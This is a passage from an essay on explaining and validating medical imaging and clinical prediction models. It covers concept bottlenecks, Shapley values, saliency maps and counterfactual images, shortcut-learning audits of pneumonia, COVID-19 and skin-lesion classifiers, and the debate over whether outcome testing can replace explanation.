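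When a radiologist corrects a leaky concept, she also overwrites the information hidden in it, which can make the prediction worse. Koh and colleagues saw this in a joint model trained with little weight on the concepts. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones, as a clinician who was right about every finding would do, slightly increased its error.

Some newer models deliberately let information bypass the bottleneck. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) grades knee arthritis from 50 measured features together with the image itself. Its agreement with the reference grades was 0.844, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers set all 50 features to zero, agreement was still 0.745, so much of the prediction came directly from the image. Setting only the ten bone-spur features to zero lowered agreement by 0.004. A radiologist who corrected those ten features would usually change the model's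 grade very little, even though she might reasonably assume that the model relied on them.

Researchers have also tried to train models so that corrections do less harm. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sets of breast ultrasound images, with experts' labels for six kinds of finding. It measured how much corrections improved predictions separately from how much they worsened them. Models were trained for either the worst correction or the average one. In all 21 comparisons from the same starting predictions, worst-case training reduced the harm but reduced the benefit by more, so corrections helped less overall. The uncorrected models had AUCs of about 0.97 on one image set and 0.72 on another, and they were weak at predicting the findings.

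The corrections in these ultrasound tests were again simulated. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) gave concept models to 705 people, none of them recruited as clinicians. In one study, participants judging whether emails were fraudulent were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the model's answer alone and 83% with its concepts as well, but the last two figures did not differ significantly. The concepts helped more on emails the model got wrong, which participants judged correctly 68% of the time with the concepts and 55% with the answer alone. Across this study and a second one on sparrows, people benefited from the concepts only when they found the task hard, could easily recognise the concepts and actively changed them.

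## The case for explaining a black box after it is trained

Readable image models need labelled findings and can lose accuracy, as the concept bottlenecks did on the bird photographs. A hospital that wants the most accurate software for reading X-rays will therefore usually choose among black boxes. One of the pneumonia networks discussed below has about seven million weights, too many for anyone to read one by one.

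A post hoc explanation can be useful to an auditor even if it doesn't fully describe how the model works. She wants to know whether anything medically irrelevant drives the model's output, and an explanation can suggest what to test, including changes she would never have thought of trying. Rudin objects that any explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, but an auditor can check what the explanation suggests. If a heat map highlights the corner of an X-ray, she can cover the corner, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes. That test works even if the heat map was misleading.

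### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In a prediction model, the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for a patient and the prediction without any of that patient's features. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

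Suppose a chest X-ray shows both a scanner marker and a lung opacity, a pale patch that can be a sign of pneumonia. The model's predicted risk is 10% with neither feature, 40% with the marker alone, 30% with the opacity alone and 80% with both.

| Order of arrival | Marker adds | Opacity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Marker first | 30 points (10% to 40%) | 40 points (40% to 80%) |
| Opacity first | 50 points (30% to 80%) | 20 points (10% to 30%) |
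| Average | 40 points | 30 points |

The marker accounts for 40 percentage points of the rise from 10% to 80%, and the opacity accounts for the other 30. An auditor would see at once that more than half of the rise comes from the marker, which has no medical meaning.

For n features, the share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only those features. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, that fraction is always one half. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S.

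If a model only adds up its terms, the order in which features are added makes no difference, and each feature's Shapley value is the amount its own term contributes. The values are harder to interpret when features interact. In the example, the marker alone adds 30 points, the opacity alone adds 20, and another 20 appear only when both are present. The method splits these last 20 equally, so the marker gets 40 points, but erasing it would lower the predicted risk by 50, from 80% to 30%. A second model could predict 10% with neither feature, 50% with the marker alone, 40% with the opacity alone and 80% with both. Its Shapley values would be identical, yet erasing the marker would lower the risk by only 40 points. To learn the effect of removing a feature, an auditor therefore has to remove it and see how the prediction changes.

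Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the predictions. The shares then depend on which patients it uses, and some of the combinations describe people who could not exist. The number of feature sets also doubles with every added feature, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of the orders in which features can be added. For images, it usually treats patches of pixels as the features. But the method needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor can use it on a model whose owner won't disclose how it works.

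### Gradient saliency

Gradient methods do need access to the model's internals. A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as one pixel becomes slightly brighter. The simplest saliency value for pixel i is |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|, where x is the image and f(x) is the output. One backward pass through the network gives this value for every pixel, or 50,176 values for a 224 × 224 image.

A saliency map based on gradients can miss a feature when the model's output is already at its maximum. Suppose the output rises steadily with a marker's brightness until the marker is half bright, then stays at its maximum of 1. For a fully bright marker the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the marker blank even though the prediction depends entirely on it.

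DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used a method called Expected Gradients that avoids this:

φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

The software picks a random reference image x′ from a background collection and a random number α between 0 and 1. It blends the reference with the patient's image, where α = 0 gives the reference and α = 1 gives the patient's image. It then computes the gradient for the blend and multiplies it by the difference between the two images at that pixel. E denotes the average over many repetitions. With a black reference image, the marker in the example has a gradient of 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 1, so the marker now gets credit for the whole output.

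The values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for this patient and the average output for the background images. The choice of background therefore determines which comparison the map explains. DeGrave and colleagues used X-rays of people without COVID-19, so their maps show what made the output for one patient differ from the output for a typical negative image. For several X-rays, they also tried a background from a different dataset and got similar maps.

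### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, the default method in some of the newer work below, produces a coarser map. In the usual kind of image network, each layer slides small pattern detectors over the previous layer's output, and the image shrinks along the way. By the last of these layers, a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray may have become a 7-by-7 grid. Each of the layer's hundreds of detectors gives one number per square, which measures how strongly its pattern is present there.

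Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the chosen output, such as the score for pneumonia, with respect to each of these numbers. It averages the gradients over each detector's 49 squares to get that detector's weight. It multiplies each detector's grid by its weight, adds up the grids and sets negative totals to zero, which leaves only evidence in favour of the chosen output. Finally, it stretches the resulting grid over the original image.

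Each square covers a block of the X-ray 32 pixels wide. The map can therefore highlight a corner, but if that corner contains both a marker and the top of a shoulder, the map may not show which one influenced the model.

### Counterfactual images

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction, but the viewer still has to work out what about those parts mattered. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes counterfactual images as a completely different kind of explanation. Software alters the image until the classifier's prediction changes, and the viewer compares the two versions. Mertes, Huber and colleagues expect this to be particularly useful in medicine, where the relevant information is often a texture or a structure.

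DeGrave and colleagues made their counterfactual X-rays with a CycleGAN, a set of four networks. One generator turns negative X-rays into positive ones, and another does the reverse. Two discriminators learn to tell real X-rays of each kind from generated ones, while the generators learn to make images that the discriminators classify as real. This alone would not preserve the patient's anatomy, because a generator could succeed by turning every X-ray into the same convincing positive. Training therefore also requires an image that passes through both generators to nearly match the original, pixel by pixel.

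The networks took about a week to train on one graphics card, compared with about five hours for the classifier they were meant to explain. They make no use of the classifier, so the changes they make to images show how the two groups differ in the data. To find out whether the classifier relies on the same differences, researchers have to run it on the altered images and check whether its output changes.

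Other methods use the classifier from the start. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, describes two simulators that add or remove disease patterns in a brain scan to raise or lower the classifier's confidence. The simulated patterns correlated highly with the true ones. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) used classifier-guided diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, on retinal scans. Eye specialists could hardly distinguish the results from real images. Realistic counterfactuals are easier for doctors to interpret, but they can still differ from the original image in several ways, and the classifier may have responded to only one of them.

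### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and used 3,807 X-rays from Indiana for external validation. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The gap partly reflects the patients, since most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling also differed, as a Mount Sinai image counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

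A network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. This gap was the first sign of a problem, because a network can do well on the combined test just by recognising the hospitals. In most pairs of a sick and a healthy patient in that test, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. After outside review, the researchers added a trivial model that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and it had an AUC of 0.861.

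In Indiana, the combined network's AUC was 0.815, much lower than its internal score of 0.931 but higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of the networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai images alone. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are imprecise. The results suggest that recognising the hospital inflated the internal score more than it harmed predictions elsewhere.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. They then made activation maps, using a predecessor of Grad-CAM that relies directly on the weights of the network's last layer. In 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 squares in each map were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative because technicians place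 a metal letter there to mark the patient's left or right side.

The maps describe the network that recognised hospitals, so they show which cues were available to the pneumonia network but not whether it used them. Evidence that it did came from an experiment that needed no explanation method. The researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

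| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network performed on images from the hospitals where it was trained. When the hospital had no predictive value, the network performed about equally well on those images and on images from elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, though not that they recognised it by the metal letter. Most of the image contained clues to which hospital it came from, so covering the letters would probably not have helped.

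The heat maps also contributed little to another discovery. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so the department was another potential shortcut. The researchers learned the reason for the perfect score only when they looked through the images themselves. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's scans with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. The scans also carried distinctive text. A heat map can highlight text, but inverted colours affect the whole image, so there is no single region to highlight.

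### COVID-19 models that read the markings

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In a 2021 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, DeGrave and colleagues investigated what such networks were using to make their predictions. Research groups had published instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves, and the same instructions can produce different networks, so the team built and audited hundreds of its own.

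The first dataset was built the usual way, by combining 408 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. The second was supposed to be cleaner, since its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. They report AUCs of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other one. The networks therefore lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

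A drop like this can have causes other than flawed reasoning, and the team checked several. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The positive images from scientific papers might have shown unusually obvious disease, so the team also relabelled the Spanish images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on images for scientific papers, the image edges and bottom corners, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19. The counterfactual images partly matched the saliency maps. To turn a negative X-ray into a positive one, the generator made both lungs more opaque, which is a genuine sign of the disease. But it also often added or removed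 letters and other annotations, and it changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the opposite answer when the team fed them the altered images.

The third method was to edit X-rays by hand. In one test, the researchers swapped the letters marking left or right between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of about 99%. For comparison, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None lowered the positive image's output as much as the letter did, and only four raised the negative image's output as much.

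They ran a similar test on the shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images because of how the patients were positioned. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners raised the log-odds by about 6.5. The predicted probability was still below 1%, so this shortcut was too weak on its own to change the diagnosis.

In this audit, the drop in AUC showed that there was a problem, the saliency maps suggested causes, and two further methods confirmed the most important one. The case for explanation rests largely on that sequence, because a developer with only the AUC would have known that something was wrong but not what to look for. The hand edits are the part of the audit that critics of heat maps have least reason to doubt.

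DeGrave and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that hospitals should not deploy medical models without explanations, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. A network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, and whether the beam passed through the chest from the front or the back, even when the X-ray comes from a hospital outside its training data. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both the old hospital and the new one, a model that relies on sex will do well in external validation. The researchers therefore suspect that shortcuts produced part of even the performance that remained at new hospitals, and they attribute only a minority of the total to real signs of disease. This last estimate is less secure than the rest, because they showed that networks can detect the direction of the beam at new hospitals but did not show how much their COVID-19 classifiers relied on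 it there.

Some shortcuts have no location for a saliency map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks to detect two of these, differences in sharpness and contrast. If a sharpness detector can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, then sharpness predicts the label and a model could exploit it. Both shortcuts were present in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither was present in three collections curated by medical professionals. An auditor can run this check before anyone trains a diagnostic model, though it only shows that a shortcut is available.

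### Skin marks and doctors' descriptions

Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, so ink is more likely to appear in photographs of melanoma. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested whether a network used the ink as a shortcut by comparing its scores for the same moles with and without ink. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* lists this among the known cases. The ink raised the melanoma scores, so the network gave many more false alarms on harmless moles. Cropping the ink out of the pictures removed the problem. Heat maps also pointed to the ink, which was useful confirmation of a shortcut the doctors already suspected.

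Counterfactual images are more useful when nobody suspects a particular flaw in advance. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied them to several skin-lesion classifiers in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023). For each photograph, the software generated versions that a classifier scored as more or less likely to be melanoma, and dermatologists described how they differed. The dermatologists found that the classifiers relied partly on features dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. The versions also differed in the texture of the surrounding skin and in colour balance, neither of which should affect the diagnosis.

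This division of labour makes sense because software can generate thousands of pairs of images, but it takes medical training to recognise that one change is a sign of cancer and another comes from the camera. A heat map over the lesion could not have separated the pigment from the colour balance, since both are in the same place. The descriptions still need to be tested. If a counterfactual changes the pigment and the colour balance together, an auditor has to alter only the colour balance in real photographs to find out how much it affects the model's output.

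### Locating cues that people cannot see

A patient's sex affects an X-ray in ways that are harder to see than ink or metal letters, and examining heat maps one at a time may not reveal that a model relies on it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) turns heat maps into a statistical test called OSCAR, which uses three networks: the model under audit, one that learns the same diagnosis from data in which the disease is equally common in men and women, and one that learns to recognise sex.

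OSCAR makes a heat map for each network and each test image and divides it into regions, for example with a grid. It ranks the regions by importance, then takes the median rank of each region over all the images. This gives one ranking per network. The audited network and the sex-recognising network might rank regions similarly just because both rely on the middle of the chest. To correct for this, OSCAR removes whatever the balanced network's ranking can account for, then measures the correlation between what is left of the other two rankings. If what is left matches, the audited network probably relies on sex.

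The researchers tested this on chest X-rays with a bias they had planted. The networks had to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Of the 10,000 training images, 4,975 showed women with the condition and 4,975 showed men without it. Only 25 showed women without it, and 25 showed men with it. The correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another, and it fell toward zero as the researchers added images that broke the link between sex and disease.

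Accuracy also pointed to the shortcut. On balanced test images, the biased networks were right only about 26% and 35% of the time for the combination of sex and diagnosis they handled worst, while the balanced networks did much better. An auditor who can already sort patients by sex could have caught this planted flaw from the accuracy figures alone. OSCAR adds a map of where the cue lies. For chest X-rays the map was diffuse, and the researchers think this may be partly because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image. They caution that this human explanation may not match how the networks work.

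With OSCAR, someone still has to guess which attribute the model may be using as a shortcut and supply labels for it, but the auditor no longer has to guess what that attribute looks like in an image. The method works only if the images line up well enough for the same region to show roughly the same anatomy in each patient. Any fault in the heat maps also carries over into the results. Separate experiments test whether heat maps show what a model actually uses.

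In the same work, the researchers tested a popular quick way to find shortcuts, which is to check whether a network's internal numbers contain the suspect information. They attached a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to the second-to-last layer of each network and trained it to predict sex. For one type of network, the probe's AUC was 0.924 on the biased version and 0.909 on the balanced version, even though only the biased version did badly on the minority groups. For the other type, the gap was larger, 0.877 against 0.758. The probe's score was therefore a poor indicator of whether a network relied on sex for the diagnosis.

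### Probing MedCLIP for chest drains

Probes can also show how a prediction develops inside a network. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used them on MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 probes at successive depths, each trained to predict the diagnosis from the numbers the network computes at that depth.

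Their main suspect was the chest drain, a tube used to treat pneumothorax (collapsed lung). A model that detects the tube will recognise patients who are already being treated and may miss those who have just arrived in the emergency department. As Zech and colleagues had warned, this flaw, like the asthma pattern, could go undetected in external validation because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. It is therefore a good test of what explanation methods can add.

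Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network, trained on the NIH images, whose AUC was 0.940 for patients with drains and 0.770 for patients without. The gap was much smaller in MedCLIP, at 0.840 against 0.812. Researchers who planted artificial shortcuts in other networks had found that a localised cue, such as a red square, affected confidence mainly in the later layers, while noise spread over the whole image affected it earlier. The probes of MedCLIP showed that confidence stayed low through the first 13 of 16 blocks and then rose, which fits a localised cue such as a drain.

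The confidence curve also fits other explanations. Confidence rose by similar amounts in pneumothorax patients with and without drains, and a network may recognise a collapsed lung only in its later layers. Among patients without pneumothorax, the model was more confident about those with drains. But the researchers measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, so the curve doesn't show whether the drains pushed the model toward the wrong diagnosis. Digitally removing drains from X-rays and rerunning the model would be a more direct test.

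In a second experiment, the researchers looked for differences between two makes of X-ray machine in images from Spain. Confidence jumped in the early layers, as it had with artificial noise. But only four test images from one machine showed pneumothorax, and that machine's images also had an "R" in the corner, so the researchers could not tell whether the cue was diffuse or local.

They then looked at some of the X-rays. People had labelled the drains in patients with pneumothorax, but another network had labelled them in everyone else. Three of the five images the researchers examined from the second group were labelled "no drain" but showed one. One of the Spanish images, which had labels for lung diseases, was an X-ray of a skull.

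## The case for testing outcomes instead of asking for reasons

The audits of the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks started from gaps in AUC, which the researchers found without an explanation method. Some philosophers and doctors think medicine should rely mainly on evidence of that kind. They would judge a black-box model like a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, by testing whether it helps patients and then monitoring whether it keeps helping them. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using a model's output if the model has met medicine's safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. On the opposing Explanation View, the clinician also needs a post hoc explanation of why the model produced that output.

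### The comparison with drugs

London's argument begins with treatments that doctors already use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reject London's conclusion but report that other writers give similar examples, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy.

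London also argues that medical theories are a poor guide to what works. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials disproved this theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped it early because these people developed lung cancer and died more often than those in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers had some theory of why they should work. An engineer who can explain why a bridge will stand has good evidence that it will, because engineers know most of the relevant causes. Doctors know far fewer of the causes in their field, so London gives more weight to a trial result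 than to an explanation.

His last premise is that doctors' own judgement is opaque. Many patients differ from trial participants, and a doctor who adjusts treatment for them relies on associations she may be unable to explain. Researchers can at least measure a model's accuracy and improve it.

A good test score alone doesn't justify using a model in a hospital. London would restrict each model to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. Developers would test the model on several datasets and look for conditions in which it fails. They would then compare it with current care in prospective trials, which follow new patients and measure outcomes that matter to them, and hospitals would keep auditing it after adoption. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes the underlying reasoning as a consistency argument: if medicine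 holds models to the same standards of evidence as other interventions, it has to tolerate some of the same opacity.

A related argument is that explaining a model is like reasoning from mechanisms, which evidence-based medicine generally gives less weight than trial results. On this view, explanations are worth having only as far as they improve a model's performance or give people good reason to trust it.

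The comparison with drugs sets a demanding standard. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, whereas an AUC computed from old records measures how well a model's predictions match those records. A tablet also contains the same chemical in every hospital, while a model's input data depend on each hospital's scanners, test-ordering habits and record-keeping. A successful trial at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the next for a model than for a drug.

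### Trusting a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar position by asking what justifies a belief. Suppose a model classifies skin lesions, and a second program reports that the model relies on the lesions' size, shape and colour. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program, which might have left out something important. If it is as opaque as the model, she has the same difficulty deciding whether to trust it.

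Durán and Jongsma instead propose computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its steps. To judge whether a process is reliable, they look at how well it matches known solutions and experimental data, whether its results hold when its assumptions change, how earlier uses turned out, and what experts think of it. They would also count transparency as evidence of reliability, although they don't think it is enough by itself.

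Durán and Jongsma's objection to explanations is a good one against post hoc methods, but it doesn't apply to readable models, which need no second program to explain them. The phrase "most of the time" is also a problem, because a model's reliability depends on which patients one counts. Suppose a model is wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 2% of the total, and right about 97% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%. A doctor who relies on that figure will be wrong about every patient in the small group, and she can't look up the accuracy for that group unless somebody has identified it. Durán and Jongsma do recognise that reliability varies between institutions, and note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

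They also deny that a trustworthy result tells a doctor what to do. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, two doctors may accept the prediction and still treat the baby differently. One may give antibiotics at once to be safe. The other may wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected.

### Explanations of single predictions

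In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that clinicians should not rely on post hoc explanations to justify individual predictions. Holm sets out the main reason, known as the interpretability gap. A clinician looking at a heat map has to guess what about the highlighted area influenced the prediction. Because people tend to see confirmation of what they already think, she will probably assume that the model responded to whatever she would have looked for herself.

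For example, an X-ray might show a collapsed lung and a chest drain in the same part of the chest. If the heat map highlights that part, a radiologist will naturally conclude that the model detected the collapse, even if it detected only the drain. Without the map, she would have known that she couldn't tell what the model was using. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* draws on the same article to conclude that current methods cannot give clinicians the reasons behind a prediction for an individual patient.

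Ghassemi raised a related worry in a 2020 talk, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. People over-trust a machine when they believe it can do something they can't, or when they expect it to reduce a risk, and both conditions are common in emergency and intensive care. An explanation may increase that trust whether or not the prediction is right. She thinks doctors would benefit more from knowing when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population.

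Instead of explanations at the bedside, the 2021 article recommends validating models across as many different populations as possible and showing that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups do not bear a disproportionate share of the harm. Ghassemi still wants developers and auditors to use explanations to find flaws and biases, so her argument is compatible with audits like DeGrave and colleagues'.

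Holm replies that written descriptions can narrow the interpretability gap by naming the feature that mattered. He also points out that a simplified account can be a genuine explanation, as the ideal gas law misdescribes real gases but helps people understand them. The comparison is weaker for an individual patient, because physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, while a clinician looking at one heat map usually doesn't know when such maps fail. Holm accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models, but he thinks it is too early to assume that they never will.

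### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Researchers can sometimes find bias from a model's outputs alone, although *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) lists bias being harder to detect among the common fears about black boxes. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one by comparing the health of Black and White patients it had given the same risk score.

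The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the label, because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. For example, two patients might have the same four chronic illnesses, but care for one will cost $12,000 next year, while care for the other, who has more trouble seeing a doctor, will cost $8,000. If the program accepts only patients with predicted costs above $10,000, it will reject the second patient even if the model predicts both costs exactly.

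Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. The excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

This case partly supports the Validation View, since the researchers found the flaw by comparing scores with patients' health, without examining how the algorithm computed the scores. But ordinary validation would have missed it. Testing the model's predictions against actual cost repeats the mistake of using cost as the label for health, and by some measures of predictive accuracy, cost did look like an effective proxy. A faithful explanation of the algorithm wouldn't necessarily have helped either. It would have shown which features raise predicted cost, and many of these, such as serious illness, are also sensible reasons for extra help. An auditor needed to know what the label was and why it differed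 between equally ill patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American company that sells electronic record systems to hospitals, also supplied a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it. The model was a form of logistic regression, and it was a black box mainly because Epic kept its proprietary details secret.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, but only about one in eight of the patients it flagged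 had sepsis. It caught 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom a warning would have been most useful.

Nobody needed an explanation of the model to see from these figures that it performed badly, and no explanation could have made them acceptable. But this independent test appeared only after hospitals had widely adopted the model, whereas if medicine treated such software like a drug, the test would have come before hospitals adopted it.

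The result also left open why the model performed as it did. In a later evaluation at the same centre, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined the timing of the predictions. Once doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures and start treatment, which adds signs of their suspicion to the record. When the researchers counted only predictions made before these signs appeared, the model did about as well as guessing. Much of its apparent skill may therefore have come from detecting what doctors already suspected. D'Amour and colleagues' kidney model raised a similar concern about the timing of blood tests. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues discovered the effect of timing without opening the black box, but they first had to suspect it and design a test for it.

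### The asthma error in a trial

The pneumonia model is a harder case for the Validation View. Intensive care kept most asthmatics alive, so classifying them as low-risk would improve the model's score on past patients.

London answers that the model isn't biased if its task is to predict who will die under current care, and that its predictions about asthmatics are correct for that task. The mistake is using them to decide who needs care, which is a causal question that the records were not suited to answer. He adds that even a simple model would learn the danger of asthma if the data described each patient's treatment in enough detail. He therefore takes the case to show that hospitals need to validate a model for the particular decision they will use it to make. He also argues that readable models may make matters worse by encouraging people to treat associations as causes.

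This account of what went wrong is convincing, and it means that no retrospective test is enough. The model's advice bears on whether to send a patient home, so testing it requires sending patients home on that advice and seeing how they fare.

A silent trial, in which the model runs on new patients but staff don't see its predictions, would not expose the error. Asthmatics would still go to intensive care and mostly survive, so the model would again look accurate. Researchers would have to randomly assign patients either to usual care or to care in which the model's prediction determines who is admitted, then compare deaths.

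Suppose such a trial has 10,000 patients in each arm, including 500 with asthma. Under usual care, 6% of the asthmatics and 12% of the others die. In the other arm, the model sends home 400 of the 500 asthmatics, and 20% of those 400 die without intensive care. It also allocates beds slightly better among everyone else, so their death rate falls to 11.4%.

| Patients | Deaths, usual care | Deaths, model decides |
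|---|---|---|
| 500 with asthma | 30 | 86 |
| 9,500 without asthma | 1,140 | 1,084 |
| All 10,000 | 1,170 | 1,170 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a large randomised trial could find no difference in overall mortality while the model caused 56 extra deaths among asthmatics. The researchers would see the harm only if they analysed asthmatics separately, or at least examined the deaths of patients sent home. Interim checks could stop the trial earlier if the monitoring board tracked deaths among asthmatics, since total deaths alone would give it no reason to intervene. After 2,000 patients in each arm, the expected number of deaths among asthmatics would be 6 without the model and about 17 with it, so the board might intervene after roughly 11 extra deaths.

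The trial also raises an ethical problem. Researchers may run it only while nobody suspects that the model endangers asthmatics, so it would reveal the error by harming them. Someone reading the model's graphs could have protected these patients without putting anyone at risk.

Letting doctors overrule the model would make the trial safer, but they would probably admit most asthmatics anyway, which would hide the flaw. The model might still do harm later in a hospital where staff had less time to question it. A safer step before any trial is to list the patients whom the model would send home but whom doctors sent to intensive care. Asthmatics would stand out on that list even if the model were a black box. The method works less well for a dangerous pattern in a small group that no single feature identifies, because somebody still has to sort the list in a way that groups those patients together.

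### Is a preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice"?

London warns that less accurate models harm patients by missing more disease and causing more unnecessary tests. He writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for these risks.

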